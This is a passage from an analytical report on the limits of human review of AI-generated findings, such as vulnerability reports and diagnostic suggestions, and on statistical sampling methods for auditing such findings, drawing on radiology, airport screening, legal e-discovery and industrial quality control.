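The better finder still leaves far fewer errors, and the volume of findings would have to grow almost twelvefold to cancel that gain. But reviewers now catch 70% of false findings instead of 93%, so an organisation that tested them when errors were common would overestimate the share they catch today. The exact rates come from baggage images and probably differ for written reports.

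The effect can also make reviewers dismiss real findings when a finder has low precision, because real findings are then the rare targets. A maintainer who has read fifty invented bug reports in a row is more likely to dismiss a genuine one.

Reviewers' criteria do not always shift in this direction. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people were told after every item whether they had been right, which seldom happens to reviewers. They also describe classification experiments without such feedback in which people did the opposite and widened a category as clear examples of it became rarer. A moderator who sees fewer serious threats might start to count milder posts as threats. An organisation therefore has to measure how its own reviewers respond.

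### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

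| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions, so differences between radiologists cannot explain the drop. The experiment is much less informative about how often radiologists follow bad advice at work. No patient depended on these ratings, and the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The imaginary product was also wrong on 30% of the later scans, which gave them many chances to become suspicious of it. They might follow a more reliable product's rare errors even more often.

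Other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which doctors who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. Trials that plant errors can establish that faulty advice causes worse decisions, but not how much harm results in practice, which also depends on how often the model errs and whether someone notices later.

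Doctors also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4, now an old model, did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning on written cases, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would address only the reduced effort, and could lead them to give AI predictions even less weight.

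A trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot, and a classifier could barely tell the two groups apart. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. If the doctors had copied the chatbot's output wholesale, their notes would probably have been detectably different. But the comparison did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

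### Loss of skill

Long use of a machine may also weaken the skill people need when it is wrong or unavailable. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres started using it to spot polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

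The timing fits a loss of skill, but nobody assigned doctors or patients to the two periods at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The study measured how well doctors find growths without AI, which is a different task from catching the AI's mistakes.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much practice people would need to keep their skill. It assumes that people learn when they work a case on which the AI fails, at rate *φ*, and lose skill whenever they leave a case to the AI, at rate *γ*. If the AI fails on a share *π* of cases, the share that people must work themselves to stay at the same level is

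*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

As the AI fails less often, people must work a larger share of cases themselves. If they learn and forget at the same rate, that share is 91% when the AI fails on 10% of cases and 99% when it fails on 1%. *The Institutional Window* puts the share for radiology above 90%, which would cancel most of the time saved.

These high figures depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. In another version in the paper, a correct answer teaches half as much as a failure, and the two figures drop to about 65% and 66%. The requirement still rises as the AI improves, but only negligibly. How much people learn from routine checking therefore matters more than how reliable the AI is, and a hospital could measure that learning.

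### The cost of vigilance

Reviewers also need a reason to stay alert. Bastani and Cachon, of the Wharton business school, argue that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI improves. According to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a rational manager might delay adopting the better AI, do without human oversight, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, even where people and AI together would give the best results.

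The problem arises because an employer can see verdicts but not effort. Suppose that a careful check costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and always catches an error. A reviewer who approves everything unread is wrong only when the machine is wrong, which happens with probability *p*. If the employer pays a bonus *R* for each correct verdict, checking is worth the reviewer's effort only if

*p* × *R* ≥ $1, or *R* ≥ $1 / *p*

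The bonus must be at least $10 if the machine errs on 10% of items and $100 if it errs on 1%. Because nearly every verdict earns the bonus, at a 1% error rate the employer pays about $10,000 per 100 items to catch one error, although the effort of checking them costs only $100.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that any scheme that pays reviewers based only on accuracy requires payments that grow without limit as the machine's errors become rarer. This includes schemes with random spot checks, bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers or more elaborate pay scales, though under some of them the payments may grow more slowly.

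The proofs assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort. Most radiologists presumably also care about their patients, although Wharton warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. Some employers can see effort directly, for example by asking for the output of a reproduced crash, and can then pay for the work itself. Checking is also not always worth the money. At $1 per check and one error in 100 items, it is worthwhile only if an error does more than $100 of harm. The paradox is most serious where errors are rare but very harmful.

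Naito adds that even well-paid reviewers have limited hours. Greater accuracy might shorten the time spent judging each finding, but not the time spent on follow-up work, such as writing a patch or a reasoned rejection. That work grows with the number of findings people accept, so a more accurate finder can increase it.

### Planted test items

Airport screeners rarely see a real gun or bomb, so software inserts fake ones into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this system, called *threat image projection*. Screeners who spot a fake learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score is too low have to retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that the system is mainly for training and monitoring. They tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

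In one set of experiments, students searched for a letter among similar shapes. Scattering 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary displays raised detection of the real targets, with almost no false alarms. In a version with eye tracking, the share of real targets that students found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

When students looked for two letters and only one was ever planted, the benefit did not extend to the other. Eye tracking suggests this is because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often, rather than inspecting more of the display. If this carries over to software, planting false reports of memory errors will not help reviewers notice false reports of missing permission checks.

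In other studies, planted targets mostly made people more willing to report something. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews earlier work in which Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and only one worked. It inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had lay volunteers search for simulated tumours, and compared the usual two readers per image with one reader who also saw many planted tumours, at equal workload. Planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity, and they advised against a clinical trial. Reviewers of AI findings who reject more false ones only because they reject more of everything will also discard real ones.

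Planted errors could solve the pay problem better, because they let an employer reward attention directly. Yin and colleagues propose making the machine's answer wrong on a small share of items and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of items are planted and each catch earns $20, a careful reviewer can expect to earn $1 per item, enough to cover the effort in the earlier example. The bonuses total about $100 per 100 items instead of $10,000, regardless of how often the machine errs on its own.

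Planting errors works only if reviewers cannot tell them from natural ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past machine mistakes that people corrected, but nobody can plant a kind of error that nobody has noticed yet. Planting also takes time from reviewers who are already behind. In Becker's design, they would read 20% more items. But it gives the organisation a running estimate of how many errors its reviewers catch, which it otherwise lacks.

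### Other remedies

Many other attempts to reduce the rare-target effect have failed in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which the effect persisted even when researchers filmed the searchers, made them wait before answering, or showed them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Evidence on using two readers is mixed. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which, when one person missed a target, the other often missed it too, so human reviewers can share blind spots, as models do.

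Asking reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the machine's is more promising. In Skitka's experiment, students working without the aid handled 99% of the events on which it failed, which suggests that people can often see the right answer if nothing suggests a wrong one. The tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues supports this, since making the suggestions visible doubled the share that people accepted. But neither study tested having people commit to an answer and then see the machine's. Recording a verdict first also uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, and it suits a scan better than a vulnerability report, where reviewers have nothing to judge until they read the claim.

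Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when tasks compete for attention, which is a reason to limit reviewers' workload. US rules, for example, limit how many cervical smear slides one person may read in a day. Naito suggests finding the workload at which reviewers' error rates begin to rise, setting the limit below it, and then inserting known errors from time to time to detect any later decline in performance. When there is a backlog, such a limit leaves more findings unread, but reviewers properly check the ones they read.

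Making findings easier to verify avoids that trade-off. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. AI explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, so a persuasive paragraph is a poor substitute for something the reviewer can run. In the payment formula, halving the effort of a check halves the bonus needed. A crash case that runs with one command therefore makes careful review faster and lowers the bonus needed to motivate it.

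Reviewers could also read fewer findings. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best policy in their setting was to automate cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's prediction added almost no benefit. The policy directs people to cases where errors are common enough to keep them alert but, like other selective review, it lets through the AI's confident errors.

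### Two consequences for model checkers

The worse human reviewers perform, the less accurate a model has to be to replace them. Suppose reviewers catch 35% of a finder's false findings, the share of wrong instructions that Skitka's students resisted. A model that catches 50% would be an improvement, provided it discards no more real findings than they do.

Reviewers' failure to catch false findings also makes it harder to prove that the model is better, because researchers usually judge models against human verdicts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 findings are false, and reviewers reject 35 of those and accept everything else. Their records will show a precision of 96.5%, when the true figure is 90%. If those records serve as the answer key, a perfect checker will match them on only 93.5% of findings, because they list the other 65 false findings as real. A checker that approves everything without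 reading it will match them on 96.5%, so the study would rank it above the perfect checker.

Anthropic's 94.2% precision figure could be too high for the same reason, since its reviewers know that most of the findings they receive are real. They do not approve everything, as their many lowered severity ratings show, and reproducing each flaw guards well against confirming a crash that does not happen. The risk is greater for logic flaws, where a reviewer has to decide whether some behaviour is a fault after reading Claude's argument that it is. Anthropic could measure this risk by giving its reviewers invented logic flaws, written as convincingly as Claude's real reports, and counting how many they confirm.

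## Sample audits: what checking a fraction can establish

Reviewers who properly check a few hundred findings drawn at random can support useful claims about the findings they didn't read, however many there are. Some claims, though, would take almost as much reading as a full review.

### The rule of three

If a share *p* of the findings is false and reviewers draw *n* at random, each finding they draw has a 1 − *p* chance of being real, so the chance that all *n* are real is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, 100 random findings will all be real 37% of the time, so a sample of that size with no false findings is weak evidence that the error rate is below 1%. With 299 findings, the chance drops to just below 5%.

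Statisticians usually say that a result rules out an error rate with 95% confidence if that rate would produce the result no more than 5% of the time. The upper limit on the error rate *p* after a clean sample of size *n* therefore solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this limit for small medical studies in which no patient suffers a particular harm.

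Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

*n* × *p* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no complications. After 100 such operations, the true complication rate could still be 3%.

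| Error rate to rule out | Clean random findings needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Good finders often fail this test. If only 0.5% of the findings in a pile are false, a random sample of 299 will still include at least one false finding 78% of the time. An organisation that wants to allow one error in the sample and still rule out an error rate of 1% has to check 473 findings, or 628 to allow two errors. It has to choose the sample size beforehand, because reviewers who keep sampling until the result looks good will pass too many bad piles.

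The upper limit is not an estimate of the error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using it as one, to be cautious, can cause errors in later calculations. In drug safety, for example, regulatory guidance applies the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in trials and were found only after a drug went on sale, which can make them look more common than they are, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

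When real cases are rare, even a very large sample with no false positives can fail to show whether most positive results are real. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test with no false positives in 13,000 uses, for a condition with a prevalence of 1 in 250,000. Every positive result is real if the test never gives a false positive, but only 4.9% are real if it gives one in every 13,000 uses. Both rates are consistent with the sample, since by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. A finder that scans huge amounts of nearly flawless code poses the same problem.

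The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they miss 30% of false findings, the rate at which people missed rare targets in baggage scans, then 299 apparently clean findings rule out only error rates above about 1.4%. Reviewers would need 427 apparently clean findings to rule out error rates above 1%.

### Why the size of the pile hardly matters

The rule of three does not depend on the size of the pile. A randomly drawn finding is equally likely to be false whether the pile has 10 false findings in 1,000 or 10,000 in a million. Size matters only when the sample is a large part of the pile.

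| Findings in the pile | Clean random findings needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 |
| 31,590 | 297 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 |

An organisation whose volume doubles can therefore keep its audit the same size, which is the main attraction of sampling when findings outgrow reviewers.

But the total number of findings matters a great deal if the organisation cares about the number of errors rather than their share. To rule out ten or more false findings among 31,590, reviewers would have to check about 8,200 and find no false ones. To have a 95% chance of catching a single disastrous finding, they would have to read 95% of the total. Sampling can keep routine errors within a limit, but it is a poor way to catch a rare error that does grave harm.

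### The vulnerability candidates that nobody sampled

By 2 November 2026, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software, leaving 31,590 that they had not reviewed.

The firms rejected 5.8% of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed. At that rate, about 1,800 of the unreviewed candidates would be false, but the rate may differ because the firms reviewed critical and high-severity candidates first. In May, Claude had given one of those two ratings to about nine in ten of the reviewed candidates but only about a fifth of the unreviewed ones. The margin of error of 0.6 percentage points doesn't account for this difference, because it assumes a random sample.

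A comparison of severity ratings on Anthropic's November dashboard shows how much selection may matter. It covers 1,868 findings that firms reviewed and that appear in the public ledger. Claude rated 1,430 of them high or critical, and the firms rated 1,373 of those (96%) either high or critical too. In May, the firms had upheld such a rating for only 69% of the real findings. Claude may have become better at grading, but Anthropic also prioritizes severe findings when it reports them, so a finding that a firm downgraded is less likely to appear in the ledger.

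The same data provide very little evidence about minor findings. Claude rated only 34 of the 1,868 findings as low severity, and the firms rated three of those 34 as critical. Even if the 34 were a random sample of low-rated findings, the share that deserved a critical rating could be anywhere from 2% to 24%.

Reviewing a random sample of 300 unreviewed candidates would take the firms only about 11 days at the rate they kept between May and November, about 27 findings a day. If 18 of the 300 (6%) were false, the 95% interval would be 3.3% to 8.7%, or about 1,050 to 2,750 false findings among all the unreviewed candidates. That range is wide, but the sample would be better evidence about the unreviewed candidates than the 6,376 findings the firms reviewed because they looked serious.

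### Sampling some classes more heavily

A simple random sample consists mainly of the most common kind of finding, which may not be the most important. In *stratified sampling*, reviewers divide the pile into classes, such as severity grades, and draw a random sample from each. They then weight each class's error rate by its share of the pile.

Suppose a pile has 6,000 findings rated high or critical and 24,000 rated lower, and reviewers check 300 from each class. They find that 5% of the high or critical findings and 15% of the others are false. Weighting each class by its share of the pile gives an error rate of 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%. Without the weights, the 60 false findings among the 600 checked would give 10%.

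With the same 600 checks, the two designs have these margins of error:

| | Simple random sample | 300 from each class |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical findings | ±3.9 points | ±2.5 points |
| Lower-rated findings | ±3.2 points | ±4.0 points |
| Whole pile | ±2.7 points | ±3.3 points |

The equal split gives up some precision about the whole pile to learn more about the severe findings. Whether that is a good trade depends on what errors cost. To estimate the total cost of errors as precisely as possible, reviewers should sample each class in proportion to

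number of findings × cost of an error × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is a rough guess at the class's error rate. If all errors cost the same, only about 79 of the 600 checks should go to the severe findings. If an error there costs ten times as much, about 362 should.

Even a class of findings that looks harmless needs some checks, because reviewers can learn how many serious flaws the finder graded as minor only by sampling that class.

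### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

A model can check the whole pile while people check a few hundred findings. Its verdicts may be biased, but the human sample shows by how much. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for using such a sample to correct a model's labels. For a simple share, the method is a version of an older technique from survey research:

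estimate = share the model accepts in the pile − (share the model accepts in the sample − share people accept in the sample)

Suppose a model labels 31,590 findings and calls 95% of them valid. People then check 400 at random. They reject 24 that the model accepted and accept 4 that it rejected, so the model accepted a net 20 too many, or 5% of the sample. The corrected estimate of the valid share is 95% − 5% = 90%.

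The margin of error depends mostly on how much the model and the people disagree. Score each finding in the sample +1 if only the model accepted it, −1 if only the people did, and 0 if they agreed. The 28 disagreements give these scores a variance of 28/400 − 0.05² = 0.0675. The model's own labels have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, spread over the whole pile. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.0675 / 400 + 0.0475 / 31,590) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

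Without the model's labels, finding 90% of the 400 valid would have given a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or about 2.9 points. Reducing that to 2.6 points would have taken about 530 human checks, so more than 31,000 model labels saved about 130 checks. Labeling another million findings with the model would hardly reduce the margin, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 human checks.

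If the model is bad enough, the correction adds more noise than the labels remove, and the estimate is worse than one from the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by tuning how much weight the model's labels get, which would be close to zero for a useless model. In the example, the best weight is about 0.73, which reduces the margin to 2.5 points.

The method makes no assumption about how good the model is, but the findings people check must be a random sample of the same pile. The model must also be independent of that sample. If a team has adjusted its instructions until it did well on those 400 findings, the sample will understate the model's errors on the rest.

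*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. A basic version of this can be applied to the example. In the sample, the model accepted 98.9% of the valid findings and 60% of the false ones. If a share *v* of the pile is valid, the model should accept 0.989 × *v* + 0.6 × (1 − *v*) of the pile, which equals its actual 95% when *v* is 90%. The weak point is the 60%, which comes from only 40 false findings. The model may also be more accurate on some kinds of finding than on others, so the paper includes a version that treats each kind separately.

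### The limit on what a model judge can save

The small saving in the example is typical. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can save more than half of the human labels. For findings, this limit applies when the share of findings the checker judges correctly is no higher than the finder's precision. The proof also assumes the checker is right at least half of the time.

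They start from the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be. From it they show that a judge's labels can make the human sample worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

times its actual size, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. This holds however many labels the judge produces. They then show that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half if the judge is no better than the model, so the multiplier cannot exceed 2.

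Suppose that 100 of 1,000 findings are false, so the finder's precision is 90%. A checker that is right at most 90% of the time makes at least 100 mistakes on them. If it rejects 70 of the false findings, it passes the other 30, so at least 70 of its mistakes must be rejections of real findings. However many false findings it rejects, it rejects at least as many real ones, so at most half of its rejections are correct.

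The most useful checker of this kind rejects all 100 false findings along with 100 real ones. People then know that everything it passed is real, but they still have to find out how many of the 200 rejected findings are real. Before the check, the variance was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Afterwards, a fifth of the findings are an even mix and the rest are certain, which leaves a variance of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The multiplier is 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8, so 400 human checks would be worth at most 720. As false findings become rarer, the best possible multiplier rises towards a limit of 2.

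This makes better finders harder to audit with less human review. Anthropic's reviewed findings had a precision of 94.2%, so a checker would have to be right on more than 94.2% of findings for the limit not to apply. Even then, the gain may still be small. In the earlier example, the checker is right on 93% of findings and the finder on 90%, yet the best possible multiplier is only 1.4.

A checker with a high agreement rate does not necessarily save people any work. If 5% of findings are false and a checker rejects a random 5%, its verdicts will be correct 90.5% of the time, and its estimate of precision (95%) will also be correct. But its verdicts give no information about which findings are false, and people would have to do as much checking as before to confirm its estimate.

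Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving on two public benchmarks. The multiplier stayed below 2, often well below, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It rose somewhat when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and slightly exceeded 2 for one model that was 5% less accurate than its judge. The models tested are old, but the proof does not depend on their age.

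The limit applies to measuring a finder, so a checker that saves few human labels may still be useful for sorting findings. Savings can also be larger where checking is much easier than finding, because the checker can then be far more accurate than the finder. The extreme case would be a mechanical check that settles whether a finding is correct.

### Missed cases and the elusion sample

An audit of reported findings can't measure recall, and people are poor at guessing it. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012), a US court ruling on document review, cites a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced legal searchers looked through 40,000 documents about a train accident. The searchers believed they had met their goal of finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%.

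To measure what a system missed, people have to look at what it discarded. An *elusion sample* is a random sample of those discarded items, and the share of real cases in it is the elusion rate. Recall then follows from

recall = real cases found / (real cases found + elusion rate × number of discarded items)

Suppose a system finds 3,000 real cases and discards 100,000 items, 1% of which are also real cases. Its elusion rate is only 1%, but it has missed 1,000 of the 4,000 real cases, so its recall is 75%.

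Small samples are nearly useless for estimating recall. If reviewers find 3 real cases in 300 discarded items, the elusion rate could be from 0.2% to 2.9%, and recall from 51% to 94%. If they find 24 in 2,399, recall is between about 68% and 83%. Even finding none in 299 indicates only that the elusion rate is below 1%, so recall could be as low as 75%.

Recall depends on the number of missed cases, so the number of discarded items matters. If the system had discarded a million items instead of 100,000, the same clean sample would be compatible with 10,000 missed cases and a recall of 23%.

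Reviewers will probably also miss some of the real cases among the discards, because real cases there are rare. If they miss 30% of those in the sample and report an elusion rate of 1%, the true rate is about 1.4% and recall is 68% instead of 75%.

### How lawsuits came to rely on samples

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over any documents the other requests that may be relevant to the case. Lawyers used to read everything to find these documents, but the volume grew too fast. EDRM's *Workflow for Computer-Assisted Review in Relativity* reports that among the largest tenth of cases on one widely used review system, the median case grew from 700,000 documents in 2009 to 1.8 million in 2011.

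*Document categorization in legal electronic discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) tested whether software could take over document review from people. It used a collection that 225 attorneys had already sorted for a request from the US Department of Justice. Two commercial systems and human reviewers each sorted documents from that collection again. Measured against the attorneys' original decisions, the systems were at least as accurate as the second human review.

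*Computer Assisted Document Categorization in eDiscovery* (2010), a post on the blog of Roitblat's firm, OrcaTec, concluded that if review by attorneys is reasonable, so is any system that does as well. That is the right comparison for an organisation that can't achieve perfect review. But the study used the original attorneys' decisions, including their mistakes, as its answer key, and human reviewers agreed with each other only about 70% to 75% of the time. Roitblat also had a commercial interest in the result.

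In 2011 Grossman and Cormack made the stronger claim, as Peck quotes them, that software-assisted review can be more accurate than having people read everything, and that on average people had to read only 1.9% of the documents. They used data from the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference, a US government research programme that Oard, Baron and colleagues (2010) describe in *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*. In other work they attributed only about 5% of reviewers' disagreements to borderline documents and most of the rest to human error.

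They also cautioned that some software-assisted reviews are better than others. Critics put this more sharply in *Plaintiffs' Rule 72(a) Objection to the Magistrate's February 8, 2012 Discovery Rulings* (2012), saying that accuracy in the same research programme had ranged from 10% to 67%. Success with good systems therefore does not establish that a particular system works on a particular set of documents, and somebody has to sample its output to find out.

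The objection came from the Da Silva Moore case, in which five women accused the advertising group Publicis and its public relations firm MSL of sex discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search. The plaintiffs accepted the use of software in principle but disputed how MSL planned to use it.

Under the plan Judge Andrew Peck approved, MSL's lawyers first sorted a random sample of 2,399 emails, along with others they had found by keyword. The software learned from these examples and suggested more emails, and the lawyers corrected it in up to seven rounds of at least 500 emails each. They would then check an elusion sample of another 2,399 emails. The plaintiffs could see every email the lawyers had checked, including the irrelevant ones, unless it was privileged.

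The size of a collection has little effect on the sample size needed. A margin of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 2,401 items from an infinitely large collection, and the lawyers needed 2,399 from their three million emails.

Peck's ruling appears to be the first court ruling to approve this kind of review. He cited the parties' agreement, the volume of documents, the lack of a better alternative, the cost, and the openness of MSL's process. Lawyers would still read every email that the software marked as relevant before handing it over, although MSL could ask for relief if there were too many. The ruling therefore supports reading only a sample of the discarded items, but it offers much less support for sending out findings that nobody has read.

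The plaintiffs' best criticism was that MSL had set no pass mark for the elusion sample. They asked whether 20 relevant emails among the 2,399 would be acceptable. MSL had first proposed to review and produce only the 40,000 top-ranked emails, but Peck rejected this because nobody yet knew what it would leave out. With that cutoff, 20 relevant emails in the sample would imply about 25,000 among the discards. Even if all 40,000 top-ranked emails were relevant, recall would be about 62%.

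Peck replied that it was too early to set a number. One highly important email among the discards might require retraining the software, while several that repeated known facts might not matter. He was right that a simple count gives every missed email equal weight. But parties who choose the pass mark after seeing the result can easily persuade themselves to accept it. The parties could have agreed in advance to set a maximum elusion rate and to count any highly important email in the sample as a failure.

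In March 2012, the district judge let the plaintiffs submit further arguments against the ruling, according to *District Court Judge to Have Last Word on Computer-Assisted Review* (2012). He upheld the ruling the following month.

Human review needs sampling too. Barnett and Godjevac, consultants at a company that sold review software, responded to low agreement among legal reviewers by recommending statistical quality control of the reviewers' work. A law firm that samples only the documents its software discards cannot tell whether its own readers would have done better.

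Generative models can sort documents from written instructions, without thousands of hand-sorted examples. Peck endorsed no particular tool, so his reasoning could also apply to them, but the studies he relied on tested older software and don't show that generative models work. An elusion sample can provide that evidence, because it measures what a system missed, however it sorted the documents.

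The openness that reassured Peck is harder to achieve with generative models. The plaintiffs could inspect the examples that MSL's software learned from, but lawyers using a generative model may have only its instructions to disclose. If they revise those instructions after checking a sample, they need a fresh sample for the final test.

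## Rules for reducing review and restoring it

A sample audit measures how often a finder was wrong over one period. An organisation that relaxes review based on an audit also has to decide how many errors it can accept and what it will do if the finder gets worse.

### What skipping a review costs, and who pays

Suppose a finding is real with probability *p*. Passing on a false finding costs *F*, reviewing a finding costs *R*, and delaying a real one while it waits for review costs *D*. If reviewers catch every false finding, reviewing costs *R* + *pD* per finding on average and skipping review costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Skipping therefore pays when

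(1 − *p*) × *F* < *R* + *p* × *D*

If a false report wastes 8 hours of a maintainer's time and a review takes 4 hours, the better choice depends on the precision of the findings and the harm from delay. At a precision of 94%, roughly that of Anthropic's reviewed findings, skipping review wastes an average of 0.06 × 8 = 0.48 hours per finding. This is far less than the 4 hours a review takes, so skipping is better even if delay does no harm. At a precision of 20%, which is what curl got from Mythos if only the one confirmed vulnerability counts, skipping wastes an average of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 hours per finding. Review is then better unless delaying a real finding does as much harm as losing more than 12 hours of work. If delay does no harm, the two options are equal at a precision of 50%.

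The comparison adds up hours that different people spend. For 100 findings at a precision of 20%, a sender that skips review saves 400 hours, but maintainers lose 640. A sender that counts only its own hours will skip review at any precision, because it spends *R* and somebody else spends *F*. Even at 94%, where skipping review saves time overall, maintainers lose 48 hours that review would have saved them. The people who spend *F* should therefore have a say in the decision, as Mozilla did when it invited unvalidated crash cases.

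The formula also omits the benefits of reviewing real findings, such as corrected severity ratings. If these benefits save a maintainer more than about 3.7 hours per real report, review is worthwhile even at 94%. This is quite possible for a project like curl, where each report takes hours to days.

### Dodge's plan: inspect everything, then a fraction

Factories have long had rules for inspecting less when quality is good. In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published such a plan for goods that come off a production line one at a time. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* still includes five plans of this type.

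*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes Dodge's procedure. The inspector starts by checking every item. After finding *i* good items in a row, they check only a fraction *f* of the items that follow. When they find a defect, they go back to checking every item until another *i* in a row are good.

If *p* is now the share of items that are good, full inspection lasts for an average of *u* items and sampling for an average of *v*:

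*u* = (1 − *p*ⁱ) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*ⁱ)

*v* = 1 / (*f* × (1 − *p*))

share inspected = (*u* + *f* × *v*) / (*u* + *v*)

defects passed = (1 − *p*) × (1 − share inspected)

With *i* = 100, *f* = 0.1 and a defect rate of 2%, full inspection lasts 327 items on average. Sampling lasts 500 on average, of which the inspector checks 50. The inspector therefore checks 377 of every 827 items, or about 46%. Defects among the unchecked items get through and make up about 1.1% of output.

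| Defect rate | Share inspected | Defects passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6% | 98% | 0.1% |

The share of passed items that are defective never rises above about 1.1%, because when a process is worse, the inspector rarely stops checking every item. Quality engineers call this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*. It holds even if nobody knows the defect rate in advance, which makes the plan attractive for a finder whose precision is uncertain.

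With these settings, though, a finder with a precision of 94% would save its reviewers almost no work, because they would read about 8,100 findings on average before they first saw 100 real ones in a row. Yet the cost comparison favoured skipping review at the same precision. The results differ because *i* = 100 suits an organisation that can tolerate an error rate of about 1%, while the costs in the example justify a much higher rate. With *i* = 10, reviewers would read 17% of the findings, about 5% of the findings passed would be false, and the limit would be about 10%. An organisation should work out from the costs what error rate it can tolerate before choosing *i* and *f*.

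These figures are long-run averages. In simulations, Mayureesawan found that the formulas were very good approximations for runs of 2,000 items or more. The averages are a poor guide for a kind of flaw that turns up a few dozen times a year.

### Switching rules for batches

If findings arrive in batches, such as a week's scans, the rules in ISO 2859-1 may fit better. Its third edition is the International Organization for Standardization's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Inspectors draw a random sample from each batch, or *lot*, and accept the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. That number depends on the *acceptance quality limit*, the worst tolerable average defect rate over a long series of lots. The rules' uses extend beyond manufactured goods to data, records and administrative procedures, according to the previous edition, ISO's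 *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999).

Inspection starts at a normal level. *Tightened* inspection applies a stricter standard to each lot, and *reduced* inspection uses a smaller sample. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts what moves a supplier from one level to another:

| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 lots fail out of 5 or fewer in a row |
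| Tightened to normal | 5 lots in a row pass |
| Tightened to no acceptance by sampling | 5 lots fail during tightened inspection |
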